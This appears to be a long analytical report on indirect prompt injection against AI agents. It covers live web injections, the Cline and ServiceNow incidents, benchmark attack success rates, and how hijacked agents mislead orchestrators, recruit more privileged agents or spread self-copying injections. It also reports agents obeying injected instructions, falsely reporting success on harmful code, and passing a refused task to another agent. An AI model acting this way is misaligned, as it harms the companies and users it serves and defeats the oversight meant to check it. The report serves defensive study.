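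Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion in March 2026 that attackers were actively weaponizing indirect injection. It described 12 live cases found through the company's monitoring of the web. One page was designed to make a visiting agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account, another to make it buy running shoes, and others to make it delete a database or every file on the machine. Across all the injections the team detected, the most common aim was to make the agent produce irrelevant output (28.6%). Another 14.2% were meant to destroy data, and 6.2% to make unauthorised transactions.

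The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. Palo Alto Networks could seldom see whether an injection had worked, so it graded severity by what the injection's author seemed to want. Under that scheme, a request for a company's contact details in the footer of a personal website ranks as critical. The grading is a reasonable way to sort intentions, but it doesn't measure harm. Both companies found many amateurs and few capable attackers, and both sell or build protection against the threat they were measuring.

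In December 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks found a page advertising military-style glasses at a fake discount, with invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts meant to make the AI systems that some advertising platforms use to review ads approve the advertisement. Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad checker in use. In May 2026, the research arm of Check Point, another security company, described phishing emails with invisible text intended to get them past AI email filters.

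Ad checkers and email filters do the same kind of work as a checking agent, which means attackers have already begun to write prompt injections aimed at checkers as well as at acting agents.

Other campaigns target agents that can make payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two that the security company Zscaler documented. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both cases, the attackers first manipulated search rankings so that an agent looking for information would be more likely to land on their page. This takes more effort than hiding a sentence on a personal website, which suggests that the attackers expected to make money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that Forcepoint, another security company,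 also published evidence of live injections in the same week as Google.

The steepest increase on record is in Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), which found that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. By May they made up nearly 1% of all the prompts the company observed. Check Point Research interprets this as a sign that indirect injection is growing, because attacks through documents and agents tend to use longer text than a person types into a chat window. This is plausible, but a prompt's length is only indirect evidence of where it came from. Two months is also a short period, and some of the detections could be companies testing their own defences. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools for injecting AI agents. If such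 tools work, attackers will no longer need much skill, and the crude attacks that Google observed would be a poor guide to the next few years.

Google expects prompt injection attacks to increase. It attributes the modest activity so far to economics. Injection used to be difficult, and hijacked agents often could not carry out harmful actions reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to cut the cost of an attack.

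### Confirmed damage

Brodt and colleagues date the first financial loss to November 2024, when someone got Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. The money was real, but the case is a poor example of what a company faces, because Freysa was a public game whose makers had invited players to try this, and the attacker wrote to the agent directly.

In February 2026, an attacker compromised Cline, a coding agent that developers install on their own computers. Cline's maintainers used a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports that users file on GitHub. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), the attacker put a prompt injection in the title of a report, and the sorting agent followed it. This eventually gave the attacker the token that the maintainers use to publish new versions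 of Cline on npm, a public library from which developers download software.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), an unauthorised party used the token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. The only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. By 11:23 a.m. the maintainers had published a corrected version and revoked the token. The versions of Cline that run inside code editors were not affected.

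There were about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. LWN's headline gives the figure as 4,000 developers' machines, which may be too many, since automated systems also download packages. The severity of the outcome is also debatable. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and that the attacker delivered no malicious code, but OpenClaw has full access to the computer it runs on, and the people who received it had not agreed to install it. Willison was relieved that the attacker had done nothing more dangerous, since someone could have used the same access to steal passwords.

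Cline could have prevented the attack, because the security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the weakness to it on 1 January, nearly seven weeks earlier. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a newsletter article, says that Cline failed to respond and that, before Khan had announced his proof of concept, another bug hunter came across it and used it against the real project. Khan had tested the attack only on a copy of the project, according to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

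The sorting agent had no authority to publish software. Willison explains that it shared a store of temporary files with the system that built Cline's nightly releases, and that system held the publishing token. By tampering with the shared files, the attacker used an agent that read strangers' messages to reach a system that shipped code to thousands of people. A company would have missed this route if it had listed only the agent's own tools and permissions, without checking which other systems relied on files the agent could change.

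## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Researchers use tests to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Recorded incidents can't provide this rate, because nobody counts the hostile emails and web pages that agents read and ignored. For the best models, the rate has fallen a long way since 2024. But attackers still hijack every model in the hardest tests, and the same model can have a rate below 1% in one test and close to 10% in another.

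### How a test works

AgentDojo, which a team at ETH Zurich published in 2024, is the standard benchmark design. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel booking service and a bank.

A test run starts with a legitimate task, such as paying a bill that the user has saved as a file. The testers plant an injection in something the agent will read, telling the agent to send money to a different account. When the agent stops, a program inspects the simulated bank to see whether that transfer happened, and also checks whether the agent paid the bill. Testers need both results because an agent could avoid every injection by refusing to open any file, but then it couldn't do its job.

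Because a program checks the results, testers can run thousands of attempts and test every model on the same ones. But the program checks only for the goal the testers chose. If the injection instead confused the agent into paying the bill twice, the attempt would count as a failed attack.

Some later tests also check whether the user would notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks for the tool call that marks the message, and a language model then scores the assistant's answer from 0 to 10 on criteria that include hiding the attack. The attack succeeds only if every score is above 7. Most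 of the 41 scenarios used both checks. In those scenarios, a hijack that left a visible trace in the answer counted as a failed attack, so the agents did what the attacker wanted more often than the success rate suggests.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare, but it goes out of date as models learn to recognise the attacks in it. A real attacker whose first wording fails can try another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company dropped two of its older injection tests because nearly all recent models passed them. Injection could still work against those models without the tests detecting it.

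An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence it faces. Google tests with adaptive attacks because weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is, according to its *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. In one of Google's methods, an attacking model proposes an injection, receives a score from the system under attack and uses it to improve the next proposal. Google then measures how well the finished injection works across a varied set of conversations that the attacker has not seen, so an injection that works in only one of them gets a low score. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind applied such automated attacks to scenarios where the attacker wants to steal data. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that tries and combines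 many techniques already known to be effective.

The results of adaptive testing depend on how skilled the attacker is and how long it keeps trying. A success rate of zero shows only that one attacker failed in the attempts it made. A better attacker might succeed, as has happened with several published defences whose reported rate was zero.

### The public competition

Paying people is one way to get better attackers. Gray Swan, which sells security testing and protection for AI systems, ran a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several of the companies whose models were tested. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and Gray Swan hid the models' names from them.

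Attacks succeeded against all 13 models that Dziemian and colleagues tested, with success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable but the easiest to hijack. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several developers.

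These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and revise the text before submitting it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. This is about 13% of submissions but only 3% of all attempts, and the published rates use all attempts. The 3% figure is the right one for an attacker who is harmed by every failure, for instance because a failed email alerts the company. It is less relevant to an attacker who can practise in private on the same model and send only the version that works.

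In other ways the competition made attacks easier. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, while an outsider writing to a company's invoice agent would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. "Upper bound" is too strong, since the rate of new successful attacks had not slowed when the competition ended, and participants with more time or skill would have found more.

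The models in the competition date from 2025, and most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Their successors are much harder to hijack.

### What developers report

OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded 0.21% of the time, about one attempt in 480, against GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that percentages like these measure how often attempts succeed in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

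The 0.21% figure probably makes Astra look more resistant than it is, because OpenAI also used an automated attacker of this kind to train it. For some of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that was not used in training, to see whether the model's resistance carried over to it. OpenAI describes no such split for the injection tests.

OpenAI tested Astra, with safeguards on, against the 1,810 attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, which were selected from Gray Swan's competitions in early 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and each had the 0.21% chance of success that OpenAI measured internally, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time. Attacks written by people competing for money appear to be stronger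 than those Astra had trained against. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks that nobody adapted to Astra.

Anthropic's models do better on Gray Swan's benchmark. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had rates of 2.6% and 2.8%. Opus 5 was the most robust of the three, even though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that it is no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the benchmark, which implies a rate below 2.0% if the set of attacks had not changed. Gray Swan adds new attacks over time, so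 comparisons between Anthropic's figures and OpenAI's are also approximate.

The largest improvement is in agents that operate a web browser. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports attack success rates without safeguards of 80% for Opus 4.6 and 0.7% (one of 148 test environments) for Mythos Preview. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that is too few to rule out a true success rate of about 2%.

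Much of the protection can come from software around the model. *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate* reports that an adaptive attacker hijacked Opus 4.8 in 31.5% of browser tests when the model ran alone, but in only 0.5% with Anthropic's full safeguards. Anthropic's own browser product includes those safeguards, but a company that builds its own agent on the same model may not have them, and the 31.5% rate is the relevant one for such a company.

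Attack success also depends on the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A developer's test results on coding are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent that reads invoices would resist attacks.

### FrontierBreach

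In November 2026, PromptArmor, which sells protection against AI security risks, published *FrontierBreach*, a test that is closer to the work companies delegate. It starts from GDPval, a collection of professional tasks that OpenAI assembled, and adds attacks modelled on ones that PromptArmor's researchers had found in real products. In one task, the agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. The tasks are long, with more material to read and more steps at which an attack could take effect than in a typical AgentDojo task.

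Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the 21 models in the original test. PromptArmor later added a 22nd model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates for some of the 22 are below.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
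| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank neighbouring models. Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Claude Fable 5.2, but the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance. The differences further down the list are far larger than the margins of error, so a company's choice of model can change its risk many times over. A newer version is not always safer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had an attack success rate of 31.4%, well below that of the later K3.1 Pro.

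PromptArmor has a commercial reason to publish high numbers. It also designed FrontierBreach so that attacks would succeed against the best models, and it advertises the test as the only known benchmark with any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. Its rates therefore show what a well-informed attacker can achieve, and would overstate the success of the crude injections that Google found on live web pages. But FrontierBreach shows the same downward trend as developers' own tests, even though developers have an incentive to publish low numbers. The attack success rate against OpenAI's models fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

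Test results are less consistent about which developer is ahead. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 looked several times more robust than Astra, while FrontierBreach puts Astra slightly ahead. Li and colleagues found similar disagreement when they ran twelve models through four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the four rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Only some of those benchmarks tested injection, so part of the disagreement is unsurprising. Still, a buyer who relied on a single leaderboard could pick a model that does badly on another.

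When two tests differ in their tasks, attackers, safeguards and scoring, readers cannot tell which difference caused the gap in results. One remedy is to change a single factor at a time while still letting the attacker adapt. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws this method from a study of 14 models.

### What has changed since 2024

In InjecAgent, an early test published in 2024, GPT-4 followed injected instructions 24% of the time, and 47% of the time when the researchers added text urging it to comply. The attacks were fixed and not tuned to GPT-4, and the attacker got one try.

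The attacks in current tests are much harder to resist than those behind that 24%, so a rate near 8% for a model in late 2026 is more than a threefold improvement. The attacks now come from competitions and real attack chains, and the tests often allow several tries. The ranking of developers has also changed. Google's model was the easiest to hijack in Gray Swan's competition, but after a year of newer models, Google has the two lowest rates in FrontierBreach. Developers can evidently train away much of the weakness when they work on it.

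### Repeated attempts

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker then has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

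| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Cutting the success rate per attempt to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps if each attempt takes the attacker money or effort or might give them away, but it makes little difference if a program can send a thousand emails for almost nothing.

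Real attempts are not independent, so the chance of at least one success can be higher or lower than the formula gives. It is lower if some agents are easy to hijack and others nearly impossible. Suppose the 1% average comes from ten companies, where one company's agent is hijacked in 10% of attempts and the other nine companies' agents never are. An attacker who picks one company at random and tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of success, not 63%. If the attacker picks the vulnerable company, however, success is almost certain. Readers can't tell from the average rate whether their own company is the vulnerable one.

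Prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time per attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain. VentureBeat reports a measured rate of 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In some scenarios, attacks apparently failed however often the attacker tried.

An attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt, so the success rate for first attempts understates the risk from a fiftieth. Attackers can also share what works. Because thousands of companies run agents on the same few models, an injection refined against one company may succeed on the first attempt against another.

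In the public competition, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model rose in proportion to attempts. Participants did not run out of attacks that worked, but their overall success rate did not rise. Hundreds of people with different levels of skill, moving between scenarios, may not resemble one determined attacker with one target.

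### A company that reads thousands of documents a day

An attack success rate applies only to documents that contain an attack. To estimate how many hijacks to expect, a company has to multiply the number of outside documents its agents read by the share that are hostile and by the attack success rate.

If a company's agents read 5,000 outside documents a day and one in 10,000 contains an injection, they will read about 180 hostile documents a year. If the agents run on GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's internal rate of 0.21% applies, the company should expect about one successful hijack every two and a half years. At the 7.6% that PromptArmor measured for the same model, it should expect about 14 a year. Both rates come from careful tests, but they lead to very different decisions about whether the agent may change a supplier's bank details without a person's approval.

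The share of hostile documents is even less certain. The figure of one in 10,000 is invented for the example, and no published figure exists for invoices or support tickets. The real share may be far lower at most companies today, and most of the attacks may be crude. But it depends on attackers, who choose their targets and would have a reason to send more after one successful theft. A company with valuable data or large payments should assume that its share is higher than average and that the attacks are more sophisticated.

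A company can test its own agent instead of relying on a rate measured with someone else's tasks and safeguards, but confirming a low rate takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that the true attack success rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. They would have to start again whenever the model, its tools or its instructions changed much.

Watching an agent work cannot replace testing it if successful attacks are invisible to the user. Most of the successful attacks in the competition had to pass the concealment check. The record of tool calls would still contain the harmful action, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A company that has noticed no hijacks may therefore have missed some.

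## How does a hijacked worker redirect other agents?

Most published attack success rates are for one agent working alone. Companies often divide a job among several agents, and the one that reads a stranger's text may not have the most powerful tools. Suppose the manufacturer splits its invoice agent into a reader agent, which extracts the details from each invoice, and a payments agent, which updates supplier records and queues payments. An orchestrator assigns tasks to both. An invoice that hijacks the reader agent can't make it change a bank account, because it has no tool for that. The attacker needs the reader agent to influence an agent that has one.

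A hijacked reader can redirect other agents by misleading the orchestrator with a false report, asking the payments agent directly for help, or repeating the hostile text in its own output, so that other agents read it and repeat it too.

### Why agents believe each other

One agent's output becomes part of another agent's context. The orchestrator uses the reader agent's report on an invoice to write an instruction for the payments agent. The payments agent receives it where a user's request would normally go, and may never see the invoice. This can cause boundary laundering, in which untrusted data from one agent reaches another as if it were a trusted instruction.

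A receiving agent has better reasons to act on another agent's message than on a web page. Its job is to carry out other agents' requests, so developers can't simply train it to ignore them. The hijacked worker has also rewritten the injected text, so the message is fluent and relevant to the task and may have lost whatever looked odd in the original. Labelling the message as another agent's output may not help much, because role markers had little effect on the models that Ye and colleagues tested.

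*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025 with the same malicious command delivered in different ways. When the command was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 of the models (83.3%) ran it. When an agent that had read the document passed the command to a second agent, all 18 ran it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models had refused the command in the document but obeyed it when it came from another agent.

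The gap between 83.3% and 100% is only three models, and the test favored the attacker because Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if any of up to 18 attempts succeeded. The second agent's only job was to execute the instructions it received, and it saw the command without the surrounding document. It may therefore have obeyed because that was its job and it had little context for judging the command, rather than because it trusted other agents more than documents. The effect for a company is much the same, because many worker agents have a similar job and see just as little context.

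*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) set trust between agents at low, medium or high across 1,488 chains of interaction, and found that agents disclosed more than they should have as trust rose. Agents can also change each other's conclusions without giving orders. In group discussions that included misleading agents, *Believed but Not Said* (2026) found that between 31% and 76% of the other agents' private answers shifted, depending on the model. The shift showed in the agent's public message in only about a third of the affected turns.

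*Believed but Not Said* recommends treating messages from agents as untrusted input. An orchestrator can, at least in principle, do this with the reports it receives, but a worker can't do it with its instructions because it has no other source for its task.

### A report that misleads the orchestrator

An orchestrator chooses its next step partly from its workers' status reports. A worker might report that it has finished, could not open a file or needs another agent's help. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) showed that an attacker can exploit these reports. They tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models.

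In each test, a user asked the system to look at a web page or a file. The content led the agent that read it to misreport what the task required, and the orchestrator then had the attacker's code run on the user's machine. Attacks using a malicious web page succeeded between 45% and 64% of the time, averaged across models, and every time in one pairing of model and orchestrator. (Simple averages of the paper's rates for individual models are higher, at 49% to 77%, perhaps because the number of trials varied.) Ordinary injections, which target a single agent, almost never got the code to run.

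GPT-4o never ran harmful code when the user asked for it directly, and it usually refused. But in the web page attack, systems built on GPT-4o ran harmful code 58% to 90% of the time. The agent that read the page had passed on a false statement about its task, which a model is less likely to reject than an order to do harm. A test that only checks whether an agent obeys injected orders could miss this weakness.

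The logs also show systems getting around refusals by their own agents. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told the agent to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote it and a third agent ran it. Triedman and colleagues don't say how often this happened. The models are also old, and newer ones may handle false reports better. But an orchestrator that tries another agent when one fails is working as its designers intended, and it may not distinguish a refusal from any other failure.

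### Recruiting a more powerful agent at ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services. In its AI product, Now Assist, a feature called agent discovery lets agents find each other and work together even if no one has placed them in the same workflow. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for business software, described how its researcher Aaron Costello had used this feature to read a confidential record.

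Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. Costello also created a user account that could file tickets but not read other users' tickets. Costello then used that account to file a ticket with instructions for AI agents in the description.

When the administrator used the categorising agent on the ticket, the agent read the description and began to follow the instructions in it. The agent had no tools to make the changes they called for, so Now Assist looked for another agent that could and brought in the records agent. The records agent read another ticket, which the attacker's account had no permission to open, and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and, where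 the system could send email, to send records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The attack did not require breaking the access controls. By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of the person who started the interaction. Here that was the administrator, who was allowed to read both tickets, and the software did not take into account who had written the instructions. This is the confused deputy problem again, but with two agents. The categorising agent could do little harm by itself, but it could draw in the records agent, which never had to read the attacker's ticket.

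Agent discovery depends on three settings, and the defaults enabled all of them. The language model must support discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents must belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a customer deployed to the same chat channel, often without the customer noticing. Each agent must also be marked as discoverable, which ServiceNow did by default when a customer published it. The attack also needed the agents' tools to run without a person approving each action.

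ServiceNow told Costello that this behavior was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. Costello agreed that it wasn't a bug and told The Hacker News that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". ServiceNow's position is understandable, since customers want agents that can help each other. But the updated documentation protects only customers who read it and change their settings, and customers who don't know that their agents share a team are the most exposed.

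AppOmni recommends four measures. The first is to run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action. The second is to leave off a setting that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does. The third is to put agents with different duties in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that changes records. This would have stopped the attack Costello demonstrated even if the first agent had followed the injected instructions. The fourth is to monitor agents for departures from their original task, and AppOmni sells a product that does this. The other three measures need only changes to settings.

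### Text that copies itself

A hijacked agent that misleads an orchestrator or gets another agent to help it usually affects one job. If the hostile text also makes each agent copy it into its output, it can keep spreading without further action by the attacker. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this among cooperating agents, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the test system, the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the others refined the result in sequence. To steal data, an attacker had to reach at least three agents: one that read the document, one that could open a file of personal details and one that could write code to send it out.

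Self-copying helped injections most when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages. In that setting, injections that did not copy themselves often failed to get past the second agent, while self-copying ones could reach the last. The self-copying injections' success rate was still about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full message history, because the injection stopped spreading if a single agent failed to pass on the text. When agents shared the full history, copying helped less. It even slightly lowered the success of data theft with more than three agents, since each agent had to reproduce the text as well as do its part of the theft.

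GPT-4o ignored more of the attacks than GPT-3.5 did, but it carried them out more accurately once hijacked. Lee and Tiwari concluded that a stronger model is not necessarily safer. They also simulated towns in which GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The injected text reached all agents in a town of 10 after about five rounds of conversation, and in a town of 50 after about 11. This happened only if the attack also made the agents' memory system rank the text as important. Otherwise the agents stopped retrieving the text and it stopped spreading.

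### How far copying goes with newer models

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw rather than in simulated towns. OpenClaw is the widely used personal agent that the attacker in the Cline case installed on developers' machines. In 2,250 trials on an isolated network, the attack took hold in an agent, ran its payload and spread onward 63% of the time. The rate ranged from 40% with the model Kimi K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. When the agents had to pass the attack on in their own words, it weakened as it spread, and chains averaged three steps out of a possible five. Running the agents in OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers examined had effective controls of this kind turned on.

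An attack can spread between agents even if they don't communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a private assistant running in OpenClaw. The assistants couldn't message each other, but their users shared reports, code and other files. The researchers put an injection in one file and checked whether an assistant that read it would save the attacker's goal in its long-term memory and later write that goal into an unrelated file that another assistant would read.

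The results for the four models, averaged over 36 simulated groups, were as follows.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs that reached a fourth assistant in sequence | Estimated chance of each further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 71% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 98% |

The last column comes from a simple model of the spread. If S(1) is the chance that the original file infects anyone, and p is the chance that an infection then gets one step further, the chance that it reaches step h is

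S(h) = S(1) × pʰ⁻¹

For GPT-5.6 Luna, S(1) was 0.80 and p was 0.71, so the formula gives 0.80 × 0.71³, or about 29%, for the fourth step. The measured 24% is lower partly because some simulations ended while the attack was still spreading. Small differences in p compound with each step. By the same formula, the attack would reach a tenth assistant about 4% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and 83% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

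In three larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three infected files, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna. A few popular files caused most of the infections. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Clearing an assistant's memory would not stop the spread, because the assistant could pick up the injected goal again from the next infected file it read.

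Several features of the test favoured the attacker. Every assistant in a group ran the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack to each model beforehand. This took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped tuning for Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* infers that stronger models make a successful attack more expensive but not impossible. This is reasonable, but it rests mainly on the one model where continued tuning worked. The main version of the attack also relied on a server that the attacker ran, which a company can block by restricting where its assistants may send files.

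*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's own tests copied injected text into their own emails and files. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September 2026 and said it saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, adds that OpenAI made the discovery in June while training GPT-5.6 against attacks. In OpenAI's examples, a version of GPT-5.4 mini copied the text, as did GPT-5.5 in a longer attack through Slack messages. OpenAI now includes self-copying attacks in its training and expects future models to resist them better.

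*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that spread by persuasion, partly in teams of six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent started out committed to an idea and could only send messages to the others. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A short warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost immune. The researchers judged the risk to be "real but currently limited".

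This is good evidence that capable models can recognise and reject a harmful idea from a colleague, but it is less reassuring about routine business. Milder ideas, such as concern for the welfare of AI systems, spread among agents running models that had rejected AI dominance. An instruction to update a supplier's record looks more like an ordinary task than either of these ideas does. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attackers' goals ranged from a preference for a soft drink brand to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice. The researchers put far more effort into each attack than a single persuasive agent would.

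None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Astra is harder to hijack than its predecessors, so an attack would probably hijack fewer agents that run on it. This could matter more for an attack that copies itself between agents than for a single hijack because, under the formula, halving the chance of success at every step would cut the chance of getting through four steps to a sixteenth of what it was.

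### When dividing the work contains an attack

Splitting a job among narrow agents can also protect a company. If one agent does everything, an attacker who hijacks it can use all its tools and read everything in its context. When the manufacturer separates the invoice reader from the payments agent, hijacking the reader gives the attacker neither the payment tool nor the supplier records. To reach those, the attack has to get through at least one more agent, where it may fail.

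The experiments give this argument some support. Ordinary injections almost never got code to run in the systems that Triedman and colleagues tested, so an attacker had to write something specifically for a system of agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas spread much less through coding teams when the infected agent could contact only one colleague and had to reach the rest through that colleague. But they had developed the ideas in teams where every agent could contact every other, so an attacker who prepared for restricted contact might do better.

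The division between agents depends on how it is enforced and whether their permissions actually differ. An instruction telling the reader to leave payments alone is only more text in its context, so a fooled model may ignore it. A limit in the surrounding software still works when the model has been fooled. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) found that fixing tool permissions for each agent's role stopped every observed attempt to gain extra privileges in a six-agent system. At ServiceNow, the categorising agent had few tools, but it could call on an agent with more, and both acted with an administrator's rights.

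The agents must also not share anything that an attacker could use to get from one to another. In the Cline attack, the attacker used a shared store of temporary files. Shared memory, common folders and a message history that every agent reads can have the same effect, so splitting one agent into several achieves little if they all read and write the same notes.

If the invoice reader can send the payments agent free text, it can send an instruction. Limiting its messages to a reference number, a date and a total leaves far less room for one. The payments agent can then take the bank account from the supplier's existing record, so an invoice cannot supply a new one. This works for invoices because the useful information fits in a few fields, but an agent that summarises customer complaints or researches a new supplier has to pass on sentences that somebody else wrote.

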